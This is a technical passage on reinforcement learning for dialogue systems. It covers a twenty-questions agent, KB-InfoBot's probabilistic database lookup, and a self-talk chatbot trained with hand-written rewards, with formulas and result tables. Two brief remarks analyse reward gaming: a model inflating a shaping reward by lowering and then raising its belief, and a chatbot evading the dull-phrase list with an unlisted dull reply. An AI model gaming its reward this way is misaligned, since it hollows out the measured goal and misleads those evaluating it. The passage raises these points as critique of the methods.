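Zhao and Eskenazi took 100 famous people from Freebase, a public knowledge base, and wrote 31 questions about their birthdays, birthplaces, degrees, gender, professions and nationalities. A simulated user picked one of the people at random and answered honestly, with a 5% chance of not knowing an attribute. To make the answers realistic, they took the wording from Switchboard, a collection of real telephone conversations, which gave them 508 ways of saying yes, 445 of saying no and 251 of saying "I don't know". The agent lost if it used up 100 steps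 or 10 guesses, or if nobody in the database matched its query.

The modular baseline used similar networks but trained them separately. An LSTM classifier learned to label the replies, and a recurrent Q-network, which treated every label as correct, learned what to ask. In the table, precision is how often the agent was right when it recorded a given answer, and recall is how often it recorded that answer when the user had given it.

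| | Modular baseline | Pure reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 68.5% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Average turns | 12.2 | 21.6 | 19.22 |
| "Yes": precision / recall | 96% / 97% | 100% / 93% | 98% / 92% |
| "No": precision / recall | 94% / 95% | 95% / 51% | 94% / 93% |
| "Unknown": precision / recall | 99% / 60% | 21% / 77% | 54% / 60% |

(Zhao and Eskenazi elsewhere count each query edit as a turn of its own, so 21.6 turns may mean only about 11 exchanges with the user.)

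The pure reinforcement learning agent tracked answers very poorly. It recorded only about half of the "no" answers as "no", and when it recorded "unknown", it was wrong about four times in five. Yet its win rate was 17 percentage points higher than the baseline's, because some errors are much more harmful than others. Recording a clear answer as "unknown" wastes a question, but recording a "no" as a "yes" removes the right person from the list.

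As a rough example, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of winning. Ignoring discounting and wrong guesses, its expected return is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24. Recording "unknown" wastes a question and an edit, which delays the end by two steps and, at a discount factor of 0.99, lowers the return by about half a point. If removing the right person loses the game, the return falls from 24 to −30, a drop of 54. The agent should therefore record "unknown" unless it is about 99% sure of the answer. The baseline's classifier could not learn this because its training treated all wrong labels alike. Its policy could not compensate because it had never seen a wrong label in training.

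Still, the pure agent was probably too cautious. The hybrid recorded 93% of the "no" answers with almost the same precision, and it won at least as often in fewer turns. Each evaluation had only 200 games, so the five-point gap in win rates could be chance. The baseline also had an avoidable disadvantage, because its policy could have been trained on the separate tracker's actual errors. Without a comparison against such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from merging the components and how much from training the policy on mistakes.

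Both of Zhao and Eskenazi's agents also asked more questions before guessing than the baseline did. Much larger models still often guess too early. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with missing information, including twenty questions, and found that the models often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer.

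Larger experiments confirm that a better tracker does not always make a better system, but they are also evidence against merging the components. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues tested 16 systems with simulated users who had tasks such as finding a restaurant. One tracker, TRADE, got the full dialogue state right 48.6% of the time, and another, SUMBT, 46.7%, but when each was combined with the same policy, the system using TRADE completed 22.4% of the tasks and the one using SUMBT 27.8%. The best system was a conventional chain of separate components, with a rule-based tracker and policy, and it completed 80.9%. The better of the two fully end-to-end systems completed 48.5%. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the difference to the more detailed labels available for training separate components.

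### Beyond the toy game

Zhao and Eskenazi did not test their agent with people, and they listed the number of samples it needs as a limitation. Training took up to 120,000 steps, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 games at the trained agents' average lengths, for a database of only 100 people. Li and colleagues, whose film-ticket system came out the following year, credited the agent as the first to learn tracking and policy together by reinforcement learning, but doubted that the game would generalize. Asking "Are you located in Palo Alto?" is tedious when the system could ask where the user is. Users of a real service also give answers that are easier to misunderstand than yes or no, and they ask questions of their own.

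A later agent did play against real people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dismissed the earlier game as a toy and used 1,000 famous people and 500 questions. They trained their agent with REINFORCE for up to two million steps. It kept a probability for every person and adjusted it after each reply, using records of how thousands of real players had answered. A wrong answer therefore made the right person less likely without ruling them out. The agent won 94% of its simulated games but only 75.9% of 1,000 games with real users, who sometimes answered wrongly. A heavily engineered rival fell from about 95% to 71.3%. The win rate of Zhao and Eskenazi's agent would probably have fallen at least as much, because its simulated user never gave a wrong answer and its query could not allow for one.

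Researchers now use the same game to train language models. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model after each question for any rise in the log-probability it gave to the right answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, won 13.3% of games after imitation training alone, 24.4% after reinforcement learning without this reward, and 33.7% with it. The rise is a difference between two states, as in potential-based shaping, but Auzina and colleagues ignored any fall because that made training more stable. Like the cyclist, a model could in principle earn points by lowering the probability of the right answer and then raising it again. Their penalties for repeated questions and long games should discourage this.

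Query editing has also returned, with far fewer restrictions. In *SERL-SQL* (2026), a language model writes a query in the database language SQL, reads the result, and can revise the query before giving a final one. Its reward is 1 if the final query returns the right result, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the output breaks the required format. Zhao and Eskenazi's agent could only choose among three values for an entry on a fixed form, whereas this model can write queries its designers didn't anticipate.

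## KB-InfoBot: searching a knowledge base by asking questions

In the twenty-questions game, one wrong entry in the query could remove the right person from the list. KB-InfoBot, introduced in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2017), keeps every film in its database and gives each one a probability of being the film the user wants. It asks the user about the film's attributes and, after a few questions, offers a ranked list of five. The knowledge base (KB) is a table with one row per film and one column for each of six slots: actor, director, genre, release year, critics' rating and age rating. According to the 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, such agents are appealing because people can search a database without composing a complicated query.

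KB-InfoBot learns by REINFORCE rather than Q-learning. The two methods are easy to confuse here because several of the same researchers also built the film-ticket agent, which was a DQN.

### What a hard lookup discards

In a hard lookup, the system takes the most likely value for each slot and runs an ordinary database query for the rows that match all of them. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting a film with Bill Murray and 0.7 to the film being a comedy. It then searches for Bill Murray comedies, as it would if both probabilities were 0.99. The policy receives only the result, often just the number of matching rows, so it can't distinguish a reliable match from a doubtful one.

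Hard lookups also hinder training. If the probability of Murray rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the query returns the same rows, so the gradient through the query is zero. The reward at the end of the conversation then can't correct a tracker that got the name wrong. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), the first version of the paper, points out that developers of earlier systems usually had to train the components separately, with labels for the trackers.

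One way around this is to let the policy edit the query, as Zhao and Eskenazi did. Dhingra and colleagues object that such a query can hold only one value per slot, so it cannot represent uncertainty about that value.

### Giving every row a probability

A soft lookup computes the probability that the user wants each row, given everything the user has said so far. The table has N rows and M slots. For each slot j, a tracker supplies

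- pⱼ(v), the probability that the user's value for the slot is v;
- qⱼ, the probability that the user doesn't know the value at all.

The second number is separate because "don't know" describes the user and is not a value that a film could have.

The lookup first works out a factor Pⱼ(i) for each row i and each slot j. This is the probability of row i judging by slot j alone. It then multiplies the factors and scales the products so that they add up to one:

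P(i) ∝ P₁(i) · P₂(i) · … · P_M(i)

Each factor has to allow for both possibilities about the user's knowledge:

Pⱼ(i) = qⱼ · (1/N) + (1 − qⱼ) · Kⱼ(i)

If the user doesn't know the slot, it gives no information about the film, and every row gets 1/N. If the user does know it, the row gets Kⱼ(i), which depends on whether the database has a value for that row:

- Kⱼ(i) = 1/N if the value is missing;
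- Kⱼ(i) = (1 − mⱼ/N) · pⱼ(v)/nⱼ(v) if the value is v.

Here mⱼ is the number of rows with nothing recorded for slot j, and nⱼ(v) is the number with the value v. The formula is based on the assumption that the user's film is as likely as any other to have a blank in that column, so the blank rows get a total probability of mⱼ/N, or 1/N each. The remaining 1 − mⱼ/N is divided among the recorded values in proportion to the tracker's belief in them, and each value's share is split equally among the rows that have it.

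An example table has four films and two slots, actor and genre. For actor, the tracker assigns a probability of 0.8 to Murray and 0.2 to Gibson. For genre, it assigns 0.7 to comedy and 0.3 to action. The probability q that the user doesn't know a slot's value is 0 for actor and 0.5 for genre. The table has no genre for Film B.

| Film | Actor | Genre | Actor factor | Genre factor | Product | Probability |
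|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Murray | comedy | 0.40 | 0.256 | 0.1025 | 0.41 |
| B | Murray | missing | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.1000 | 0.40 |
| C | Gibson | action | 0.10 | 0.238 | 0.0238 | 0.09 |
| D | Gibson | comedy | 0.10 | 0.256 | 0.0256 | 0.10 |

For the actor factors, the two Murray films share 0.8 and the two Gibson films share 0.2. For genre, B gets 1/4 whether or not the user knows the answer. If the user does know, the other three films share the remaining 3/4, so each comedy gets 0.75 × 0.7/2 = 0.2625 and the action film gets 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. Averaging these with the 1/4 for a user who doesn't know gives the genre factors in the table. They are all close to 1/4 because the genre is uncertain and the user may not know it.

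Film B is almost as likely as film A, but a hard query for a Murray comedy would return only A. A looser query could let a blank match any value, as Wu, Li and Lee (2015) did for a song-search game in *An Entropy Minimization Framework for Goal-Driven Dialogue Management*. That query would also return B, but it would still exclude C and D, and there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the user wants one of those two.

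In their experiments, Dhingra and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the values from the agent's copy of the database, though the user might still know the missing values. With six slots per film, only about a quarter of the films would have a complete row.

The soft lookup has no trainable weights. It consists of sums, products and divisions, so a small change in the tracker's belief makes a small change in the probability of every row. If the user turns out to want film B, training can trace B's probability back to the belief in Murray and adjust the tracker so that this belief is higher the next time it receives the same words.

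### From beliefs to questions

The fully trained version of KB-InfoBot has six neural trackers, one per slot. Each receives the counts of the words and adjacent word pairs in the user's latest utterance. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, combines these counts with information kept from earlier turns, and two output layers produce pⱼ and qⱼ.

Dhingra and colleagues also wrote a set of trackers by hand, and most of their agents use these. They match words in the user's reply to values in the database and raise the probability of any value they find. If the agent has just asked about a slot and the reply contains no value for it, the trackers treat the value as unknown to the user and set qⱼ to 1.

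The policy could take all these probabilities as input, but there are a lot of them. In a database of 428 films, the six slots have 268 distinct values between them. Together with the six values of qⱼ and one probability per film, that makes 702 numbers. KB-InfoBot reduces them to 13: an entropy for each slot, the six values of qⱼ, and an entropy for the films. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

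H = −Σ p · log p

With base-2 logarithms, four equally likely films have an entropy of 2 bits. The four films in the example, with probabilities of 0.41, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.10, have an entropy of about 1.7 bits. The entropy would be zero if the agent were certain which film was correct.

The entropy for a slot also depends on the probabilities of the films. The agent first multiplies the tracker's probability for each value by a weight, which is the total probability of the films with that value plus a share of the probability of the films with a blank. The share depends on how common the value is in the database. In the example, the tracker gives comedy a probability of 0.7, and comedies are also the likelier films, so the weighting raises comedy to about 0.89 and lowers the entropy of the genre slot from 0.88 bits to 0.5. The lower entropy is a sign to the policy that asking about the genre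 would be less useful than the tracker's belief alone suggests.

A second recurrent network, the policy, turns the 13 numbers and its memory of earlier turns into a probability for each of seven actions. Six are requests, one for each of the six slots. The seventh, inform, presents the results and ends the conversation. The agent has no action for confirming a value, so it can check an answer only by asking again. The simulated user often gave a wrong critics' rating, and all the learned policies responded by asking for the rating more than once. In one sample conversation, the user answers 7.5, then 7.5 again, then 4.0.

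During training, the agent also samples the films it presents. It draws the first film from the row probabilities, removes it, draws the second from the rest, and so on until it has five. The probability of a particular list I = (i₁, i₂, …) is

μ(I) = P(i₁) · P(i₂)/(1 − P(i₁)) · …

This makes the choice of results a second policy, made up of the trackers and the soft lookup. An agent that always presented the five most likely films would never learn that the sixth was correct. Sampling sometimes puts such a film on the list, and the reward then reinforces the beliefs that made it more likely.

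### The reward and the update

If the right film is on the list at rank r, the agent receives

2 · (1 − (r − 1)/5)

which is 2 points for first place, 1.6 for second and 0.4 for fifth. It gets −1 if the film is not on the list or if the conversation exceeds ten turns, and every turn costs 0.1. A three-turn conversation with the right film in second place therefore earns 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 points, ignoring the discount factor of 0.99.

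The penalty for asking a question is small under this scheme. Success with the right film in first place earns 3 points more than failure, so another question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of such a success by more than about 3 percentage points.

The update is REINFORCE with an extra term for the list of films:

∇J(θ) = average over sampled conversations of [∇ log μ(I) + Σ ∇ log π(aₜ)] · (total discounted reward)

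The sum runs over the turns. The same total reward multiplies every choice in the conversation, including the choice of films, so a failure counts against the questions even if they were sensible and the only error was in the tracker.

This makes it hard to learn from scratch. An untrained agent picks films at random, so a list of five from 428 includes the right one in about one of every 86 conversations. When it fails, the reward doesn't show whether it asked the wrong questions or misunderstood the answers. Dhingra and colleagues found that with a moderately sized database, an agent that started from random weights almost always failed. The film-ticket agents used a pre-filled replay buffer, but KB-InfoBot could not, because REINFORCE needs new conversations generated by the current policy.

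It started by imitating a rule-based agent instead. In this phase, the training program adjusts the network to reduce

L(θ) = average of [D(p̂ⱼ ‖ pⱼ) + H(q̂ⱼ, qⱼ) − log π(â)]

The hats mark the rule-based agent's beliefs and actions in the same conversation. The first two terms measure how far the neural trackers' beliefs are from the hand-written trackers' beliefs (D is the KL divergence and H is the cross-entropy, a related measure). The third term is small if the policy gives a high probability to the rule-based agent's action. After 500 updates on batches of 128, training switches to REINFORCE.

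This required no labelled conversations, because the hand-written trackers supplied the targets. The agent's design would in theory allow it to learn from reward alone, but in practice somebody first had to write a complete working agent for it to copy.

### Choosing a rule-based opponent

Dhingra and colleagues used rule-based agents for comparison, adapting a strategy that Wu and colleagues had tested on a database of 38,118 songs with 12 attributes each. One program picked a song, and another had to identify it by asking about its attributes. At each turn, the second program asked the question that would most reduce the entropy of the remaining candidates. It needed 3.3 turns on average, compared with 8.3 for questions in random order and 9.3 for a fixed order.

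Most of the gain came from using the database to choose questions. A simpler strategy, which asked about the attribute with the most distinct values among the remaining songs, needed 3.33 turns, compared with 3.31 for the entropy strategy. The difference was larger (3.22 against 3.07) when some songs were more popular than others. The answers in these games were always correct, and Wu and colleagues warned that speech-recognition errors would add turns.

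The published KB-InfoBot paper contradicts itself about its version of this strategy, describing an agent that asks about the slot with the maximum entropy in one place and the minimum in another. Maximum is almost certainly right. The 2016 version uses it, and the settings in the published code, *KB InfoBot*, fit it too, since an agent stops asking about a slot once the slot's entropy has fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. An agent that looked for the minimum would begin with the slots it was already most certain about. Anyone who rebuilt the baseline that way would make it much weaker and overestimate the benefit of learning.

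### Results in simulation

Dhingra and colleagues used four databases, with 277, 428, 857 and 3,523 films. The simulated user picked a film at random, knew only some of its attributes, and sometimes gave a garbled or wrong value. The researchers tuned the rule-based agents' settings for the highest average reward. In the table, "RL" agents have a learned policy and hand-written trackers, while the end-to-end agent learns both. Each cell shows the success rate (how often the right film was among the five returned) and the average reward over 5,000 conversations.

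| Agent | 277 films | 428 films | 857 films | 3,523 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, hard lookup | 64% / 0.25 | 73% / 0.75 | 75% / 0.78 | 65% / 0.42 |
| Rule-based, soft lookup | 57% / 0.32 | 76% / 0.83 | 78% / 0.93 | 66% / 0.51 |
| RL, hard lookup | 62% / 0.35 | 75% / 0.86 | 79% / 0.98 | 62% / 0.53 |
| RL, soft lookup | 63% / 0.43 | 80% / 0.98 | 83% / 1.05 | 68% / 0.62 |
| End-to-end, soft lookup | 66% / 0.48 | 83% / 1.10 | 83% / 1.10 | 65% / 0.50 |

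In every comparison, agents received a higher reward with the soft lookup than with the hard one, and with a learned policy than with rules. With 428 films in the knowledge base, replacing the rules with a learned policy raised the hard-lookup agent's reward from 0.75 to 0.86. Switching to the soft lookup raised it to 0.98, and also training the trackers raised it to 1.10. The standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so each of these gains is unlikely to be due to chance.

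The success rates are less clear-cut. With 277 films, the rule-based agent with the soft lookup succeeded less often than the one with the hard lookup, and earned more reward only because it asked far fewer questions. The learned policy with the hard lookup was given the number of films that matched the query but not the reliability of the match, and it tended to present its results as soon as that number was small, even if those results were wrong.

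Giving the policy the number of matches seems to have helped very little. On the 428-film database, a learned policy that chose its questions without using the database earned 0.87, about the same as the one that was given the number of matches (0.86).

The table probably understates the value of the soft lookup. All the agents, including those labelled "hard", used the soft probabilities to pick the five films they presented at the end, so the comparison measures only how much the probabilities help an agent decide what to ask. An agent that also took its final list from a hard query would lose every film with a missing value in a column the query used, and would presumably have done worse.

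The end-to-end agent had the highest reward on the three smaller databases but fell behind on the largest, where even the rule-based agent with the soft lookup did about as well. Dhingra and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. The agent learns by trying out lists of films, and the number of possible ordered lists of five rises from about 1.6 trillion with 277 films to about 540 quadrillion with 3,523. A random list from the larger database is also much less likely to contain the right film. The policy with hand-written trackers doesn't have this problem, because it only has to learn which of seven actions to take.

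All the agents did worse on the smallest and largest databases than on the two in between. Size alone can't explain this, because performance depends on how well the answers separate the films. In the smallest database, no slot had more than 17 distinct values for 277 films, so many films looked alike, whereas one slot in the 428-film database had 68 distinct values.

### Testing with people

The researchers then tested four of the agents on the 428-film database with people from their institutions. These were the learned policy with the hard lookup and all three agents with the soft lookup. Each participant saw a target film and some of its attributes, and typed to the agent in ordinary English. To imitate imperfect memory, the researchers sometimes showed several possible values for an attribute, such as a rating of 6.5 or 8.7, and the participant had to pick one. The test produced 433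 conversations.

The learned policy with hand-written trackers and the soft lookup succeeded in 74% of its conversations with people, compared with 80% in simulation. With about 108 conversations per agent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice the six points observed. The rule-based agent with the soft lookup succeeded about as often but needed more turns. Both agents succeeded more often than the learned policy with the hard lookup.

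The end-to-end agent did poorly, although it had the highest success rate in simulation on this database. It succeeded less often and took more turns than the other two agents with the soft lookup, and did only about as well as the agent with the hard lookup.

The main reason was its limited vocabulary. The neural trackers had an input for each of 3,078 words and word pairs, which came from the simulator's sentences and the database. Anything else a person typed had no effect on the agent's beliefs. The simulated user said "i cannot remember" when it didn't know an attribute. If a person typed "no clue" instead, and neither word was on the list, the neural tracker would receive an empty input, with nothing to indicate that the person didn't know. The hand-written tracker would find no value in the reply, set qⱼ to 1 and move on to another slot, which is the right response. It would do the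 same for any other unanticipated reply that didn't contain a value.

The end-to-end agent also had far more weights to train on the simulator's sentences. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, its six trackers had nearly six million weights, while the policy network that worked with hand-written trackers had roughly ten thousand. The smaller network's inputs were mainly entropies and probabilities, and never the user's words. Those numbers mean much the same thing whether the words come from a person or a program.

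Dhingra and colleagues still saw a use for the end-to-end agent, because it adapts better. When they made the simulated user's replies noisier and less relevant to the questions, every agent they tested got worse, but the end-to-end agent's performance fell the least. They proposed giving people the agent with hand-written trackers first, collecting conversations, and gradually replacing it with an end-to-end agent trained on each person's way of talking. That agent would have to learn from far fewer conversations than the simulator supplied, since the batches for the imitation phase alone totaled 64,000 examples.

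Mathur and Singh (2018), in *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, judged the system's accuracy too low for practical use and criticised its dependence on a warm start. The criticism of its accuracy is fair even for the best simulated results. A success rate of 83% means the right film was missing from a list of five in one conversation out of six, and the database had only a few hundred films.

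### Unrelated columns and long tables

The soft lookup multiplies the factors as if the table's columns were unrelated. Dhingra and colleagues call this a strong assumption but make it because it keeps the trackers small. The largest tracker for the 428-film database has 68 possible values. A single tracker that predicted the film directly would have 428, or 3,523 for the largest database.

Columns in a film database are related. If nearly all of an actor's films are comedies, a film of theirs with no genre on record is probably a comedy too, but the formula gives it the same 1/N for genre as any other blank. Errors can be related as well. One garbled sentence can cause errors in both the actor and director trackers, but the product treats their beliefs as independent evidence, so the agent becomes more confident than it should be. The damage is limited because the lookup scores only films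 in the table, so the agent can't suggest a combination of actor and genre that isn't there, however much probability the trackers give to each separately.

The computation required for the lookup would be a more serious obstacle for a large service. At every turn, the agent computes a factor for each slot of each row. For 3,523 films and six slots, that is about 21,000 factors, which a computer can handle easily. A shop with ten million products and the same number of slots would need 60 million, and training would also require passing gradients back through them for every turn of every practice conversation. An ordinary database can use an index to find the matching rows without examining the rest. Dhingra and colleagues left scaling to future work.

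The probabilities in KB-InfoBot's soft lookup depend only on the conversation and the table. In practice, a service may also have the user's location and past choices, which can matter more for the ranking than a small difference in the trackers' beliefs. Partly for this reason, the later system in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) went back to hard queries. It puts the most likely value for each slot into an ordinary query and leaves the ranking to a separate recommender, which can use such information. The dialogue model gets back only a summary, such as how many items matched and whether they are available. This design, like today's language-model search agents, scales to any database that can answer a query, but the query no longer includes the tracker's uncertainty about what the user said.

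## Long-term rewards for open-ended conversation: two chatbots talking to each other

KB-InfoBot could learn from whether the right film was on its list, but small talk has no such definite result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote a reward for it by hand and had two chatbots practise by talking to each other. (This is Jiwei Li of Stanford University, not the Li of the film-ticket agent.) According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, which two of the same researchers co-wrote, this was the first attempt to use reinforcement learning on a chatbot that writes its replies from scratch.

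Li and colleagues started from the sequence-to-sequence chatbot, which gave dull replies and also soon got stuck when two copies talked to each other. In one conversation, both chatbots had reached "See you later" by the fourth line and went on repeating it. In another, one chatbot gave its age as 16, the other questioned the number, and the first replied, "I don't know what you are talking about." The other said much the same back, and they went on repeating these two lines. Li and colleagues trace the second loop to the first "I don't know", whose harm only showed up later. A return can take such delayed effects into account.

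### Utterances as actions

The state is the last two utterances, which the encoder reads as one text. The policy has no access to anything earlier. An action is a complete utterance of any length, so there are infinitely many actions. (The paper counts every utterance as a turn, so two of its turns make one exchange.)

The policy is a sequence-to-sequence model built from LSTMs, which the twenty-questions agent also used for its memory. It writes one word at a time, so the log-probability of an utterance, log π(a | s), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. Supervised training increases this sum for human-written replies, while REINFORCE adjusts it for the policy's own replies according to the reward they earned. Li and colleagues chose policy gradients over Q-learning so that they could start from a chatbot that already wrote plausible replies.

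### Three hand-written rewards

The chatbot receives a reward after every utterance. It combines three scores.

**Ease of answering** penalises an utterance that is likely to get a dull reply. Li and colleagues listed eight such replies, including "I have no idea", and defined

r₁ = −(1/8) · Σ (1/Nₛ) · log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the eight dull replies s, and Nₛ is the number of words in s. The probabilities come from a separate chatbot that had only supervised training. If they came from the policy itself, it could raise r₁ for every utterance by making the eight replies less likely. The list doesn't cover every dull reply, but Li and colleagues expected other dull replies to have similar internal representations, so that an utterance unlikely to get one of the eight would also be unlikely to get them.

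**Information flow** penalises a chatbot for repeating itself:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the encoder's representations of two successive utterances by the same chatbot, and the cosine measures their similarity. If the representations are nearly identical, the cosine is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69.

**Coherence** keeps the other two in check. On their own, they would favour a chatbot that kept introducing new subjects, which is hard to follow. The score is

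r₃ = (1/Nₐ) · log p(a | x) + (1/N_q) · log p_back(q | a)

where x is the last two utterances, q is the more recent of them (the one that a replies to), and Nₐ and N_q are the lengths of a and q in words. The first term is high if a is a likely reply. The second comes from a backward model, trained on the same data with messages and replies swapped, and is high if one could easily guess the message from the reply. A bland reply fits many different messages, so it gives little help in guessing any particular one, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *DialoGPT* (2019).

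This score is closely related to mutual information, a measure of how much a message and a reply reveal about each other. Ignoring the scaling for length and the older of the two utterances, Bayes' rule turns the sum into

2 · log p(a | q) − log p(a) + log p(q)

The last term is the same for every reply, and the middle term counts against replies that are common in general. When asked the question about last night, 2% of people answered "I don't know" and 0.2% gave one specific answer, so likelihood alone favours "I don't know" by ten to one. But if "I don't know" makes up 1% of all replies to all messages, and the specific answer 0.001%, squaring each probability and dividing by the reply's overall frequency gives 0.04 for "I don't know" and 0.4 for the specific answer, which is now preferred.

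The total reward is

r = 0.25 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ + 0.5 · r₃

Suppose one chatbot says that it loves the beach, and the other answers that it goes there every summer. The first could then repeat that it really loves the beach, or ask who the other goes with. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Ease of answering | Information flow | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 1.5 | 0.02 | −3.0 | −1.12 |
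| Fresh | 3.0 | 0.69 | −4.0 | −1.08 |

An ease score of 1.5 means that each word of a dull reply typically has a probability of 22%, and a score of 3.0 means 5%. The fresh reply is far better on the first two scores but wins by only 0.04, because coherence has half of the total weight. If its coherence were −4.1 instead of −4.0, the repetitive reply would win. The weights therefore largely determine how far the chatbot can stray from the subject, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs.

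The exact formula also matters, because following the paper or the version in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* could produce rather different chatbots. The paper does not address the fact that the logarithm in r₂ is undefined when the cosine is zero or negative. The other version first passes the cosine through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps the score between 0.31 and 1.31, so novelty can add much less to the reward. In the beach example, the repetitive reply would then score higher, at −1.05 against −1.13. That version also compares each utterance with the one just before it, which the other chatbot wrote.

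### From film subtitles to self-conversation

Training had three stages. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence model on about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. Each example paired a line with the two lines before it.

They did not go straight from there to self-conversation, because a chatbot that mostly produced "I don't know" would have had little variety to learn from. The second stage therefore trained the policy to write replies with high mutual information. Ordinary decoding can't search for such replies directly, since the backward model needs the whole reply before it can score it. Instead, the policy sampled several candidate replies to a message, and each received its coherence score m as a reward. The update was REINFORCE with a baseline b:

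∇J(θ) = ∇ log π(a | s) · (m − b)

A second network predicted b from the message and the reply. To keep the language from degrading early on, training at first used ordinary likelihood for the first L words of each reply and REINFORCE only for the rest, then gradually reduced L to zero.

In the third stage, two chatbots talked to each other. Each conversation began with a message from the subtitles. An opening like "Why?" gives a chatbot too little to respond to, so Li and colleagues took 10 million messages and kept the 800,000 that were least likely to get "I don't know what you are talking about" in reply. The chatbots then took turns replying. Conversations were two utterances long at first and grew to at most five. With five candidate replies at each step, five utterances allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different conversations from one opening message, and longer conversations would have required too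 much computation.

The update for a conversation of T utterances was

∇J(θ) ≈ Σ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where each r is now the total reward for one utterance, numbered by its place in the conversation. As with KB-InfoBot's questions, every utterance gets the whole conversation's reward. If the third utterance leads the other chatbot into a dull reply, it becomes less likely than it would otherwise have been, which is the point of the method, but so do the first two.

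REINFORCE can also credit each action only with the rewards that came after it. Including earlier rewards adds noise to the gradient estimate but does not bias it, because an utterance cannot affect rewards that came before it. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, each update used only one sampled conversation, which makes the estimate noisier.

### Longer conversations in simulation

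Li and colleagues compared a plain sequence-to-sequence model, a mutual-information model and the fully trained model by letting each one talk to itself from each of 1,000 opening messages, stopping before the eighth turn. They measured diversity as the number of different words (or pairs of adjacent words) in the replies, divided by the total number of words.

| Model | Average length in turns | Diversity of words | Diversity of word pairs |
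|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The fully trained model's word choice was nearly three times as diverse as the plain model's, though its score of 0.017 still meant only 17 different words in every 1,000. Its conversations lasted about two exchanges. Mutual information alone accounted for 40% of the gain in length over the plain model.

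Li and colleagues did not rely on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a reply matches the one a human gave, because their chatbot was no longer being trained to predict the human reply. On 2,500 examples, the fully trained model had a BLEU score of 1.28, between the plain model's 1.17 and the mutual-information model's 1.44.

The gain in length is weak evidence of better conversation, because the measure is so close to the reward. A simulated conversation ends when a chatbot produces one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two successive utterances by the same chatbot share more than 80% of their words. The ease-of-answering reward also relies on a list of eight dull replies, and the information-flow reward penalises successive utterances that are alike. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for avoiding nearly the same events that end the test. The chatbot would have scored just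 as well if it had learned to replace "I have no idea" with an equally dull phrase that isn't on the list, such as "beats me".

### What the judges read

Human judgements don't have this circularity. Li and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each comparison between the fully trained model and the mutual-information model. Two tests used 500 single replies each, and a third used 200 simulated five-turn conversations.

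| Question | Reinforcement learning won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The model's single replies were not clearly better, as Li and colleagues expected, because they had trained it to maximize long-term reward. In comparisons of whole conversations, it won six times as often as it lost. This is the paper's best evidence that the method worked as intended.

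However, the judges were reading conversations between two chatbots. The mutual-information model was easy to beat because it got stuck on "See you later", where a person would have changed the subject or left. Some of the 72% may therefore reflect a fault that only appears when a chatbot has to answer its own lines. The instructions in Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), also show that judges in the ease-of-answering test could earn a bonus for agreeing with one another. The bonus discourages careless answers, but it may also have encouraged judges to rely on obvious signs, such as a question mark.

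The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-conversation either. The mutual-information model appears to have been a supervised model that generated a list of replies and picked the highest-scoring one, not the policy after the second stage of training. Some of the gain could come from that second stage.

Later research suggests that self-conversations are a useful but imperfect guide to how well a chatbot talks with people. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), Li, Weston and Roller had judges compare chatbots on their conversations with people and on their conversations with themselves, and the two sets of results agreed closely. Facebook's BlenderBot team used the cheaper self-conversations for some design choices, but warned in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that the agreement did not hold for every system, and used conversations with people for the final evaluation. Self-conversations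 are probably less reliable for evaluating a chatbot that was trained on them, because it may have adapted to its own habits.

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, tested a version of the 2016 chatbot with human users. They completed a public implementation of it and trained it on conversations from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. Five testers each held 100 conversations with it. A conversation ended when the tester saw no way to continue or the chatbot repeated itself. These conversations averaged 4.54 turns, compared with 4.36 when the chatbot talked to itself.

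Those two numbers are close, but simulation greatly exaggerated the gap between the 2016 design and a rival chatbot. Xu and colleagues' own system, which used reinforcement learning only to choose among seven broad types of reply, averaged 7.87 turns with itself and 5.58 with people. Its lead over the 2016 design fell from 3.5 turns in simulation to about one in real conversation.

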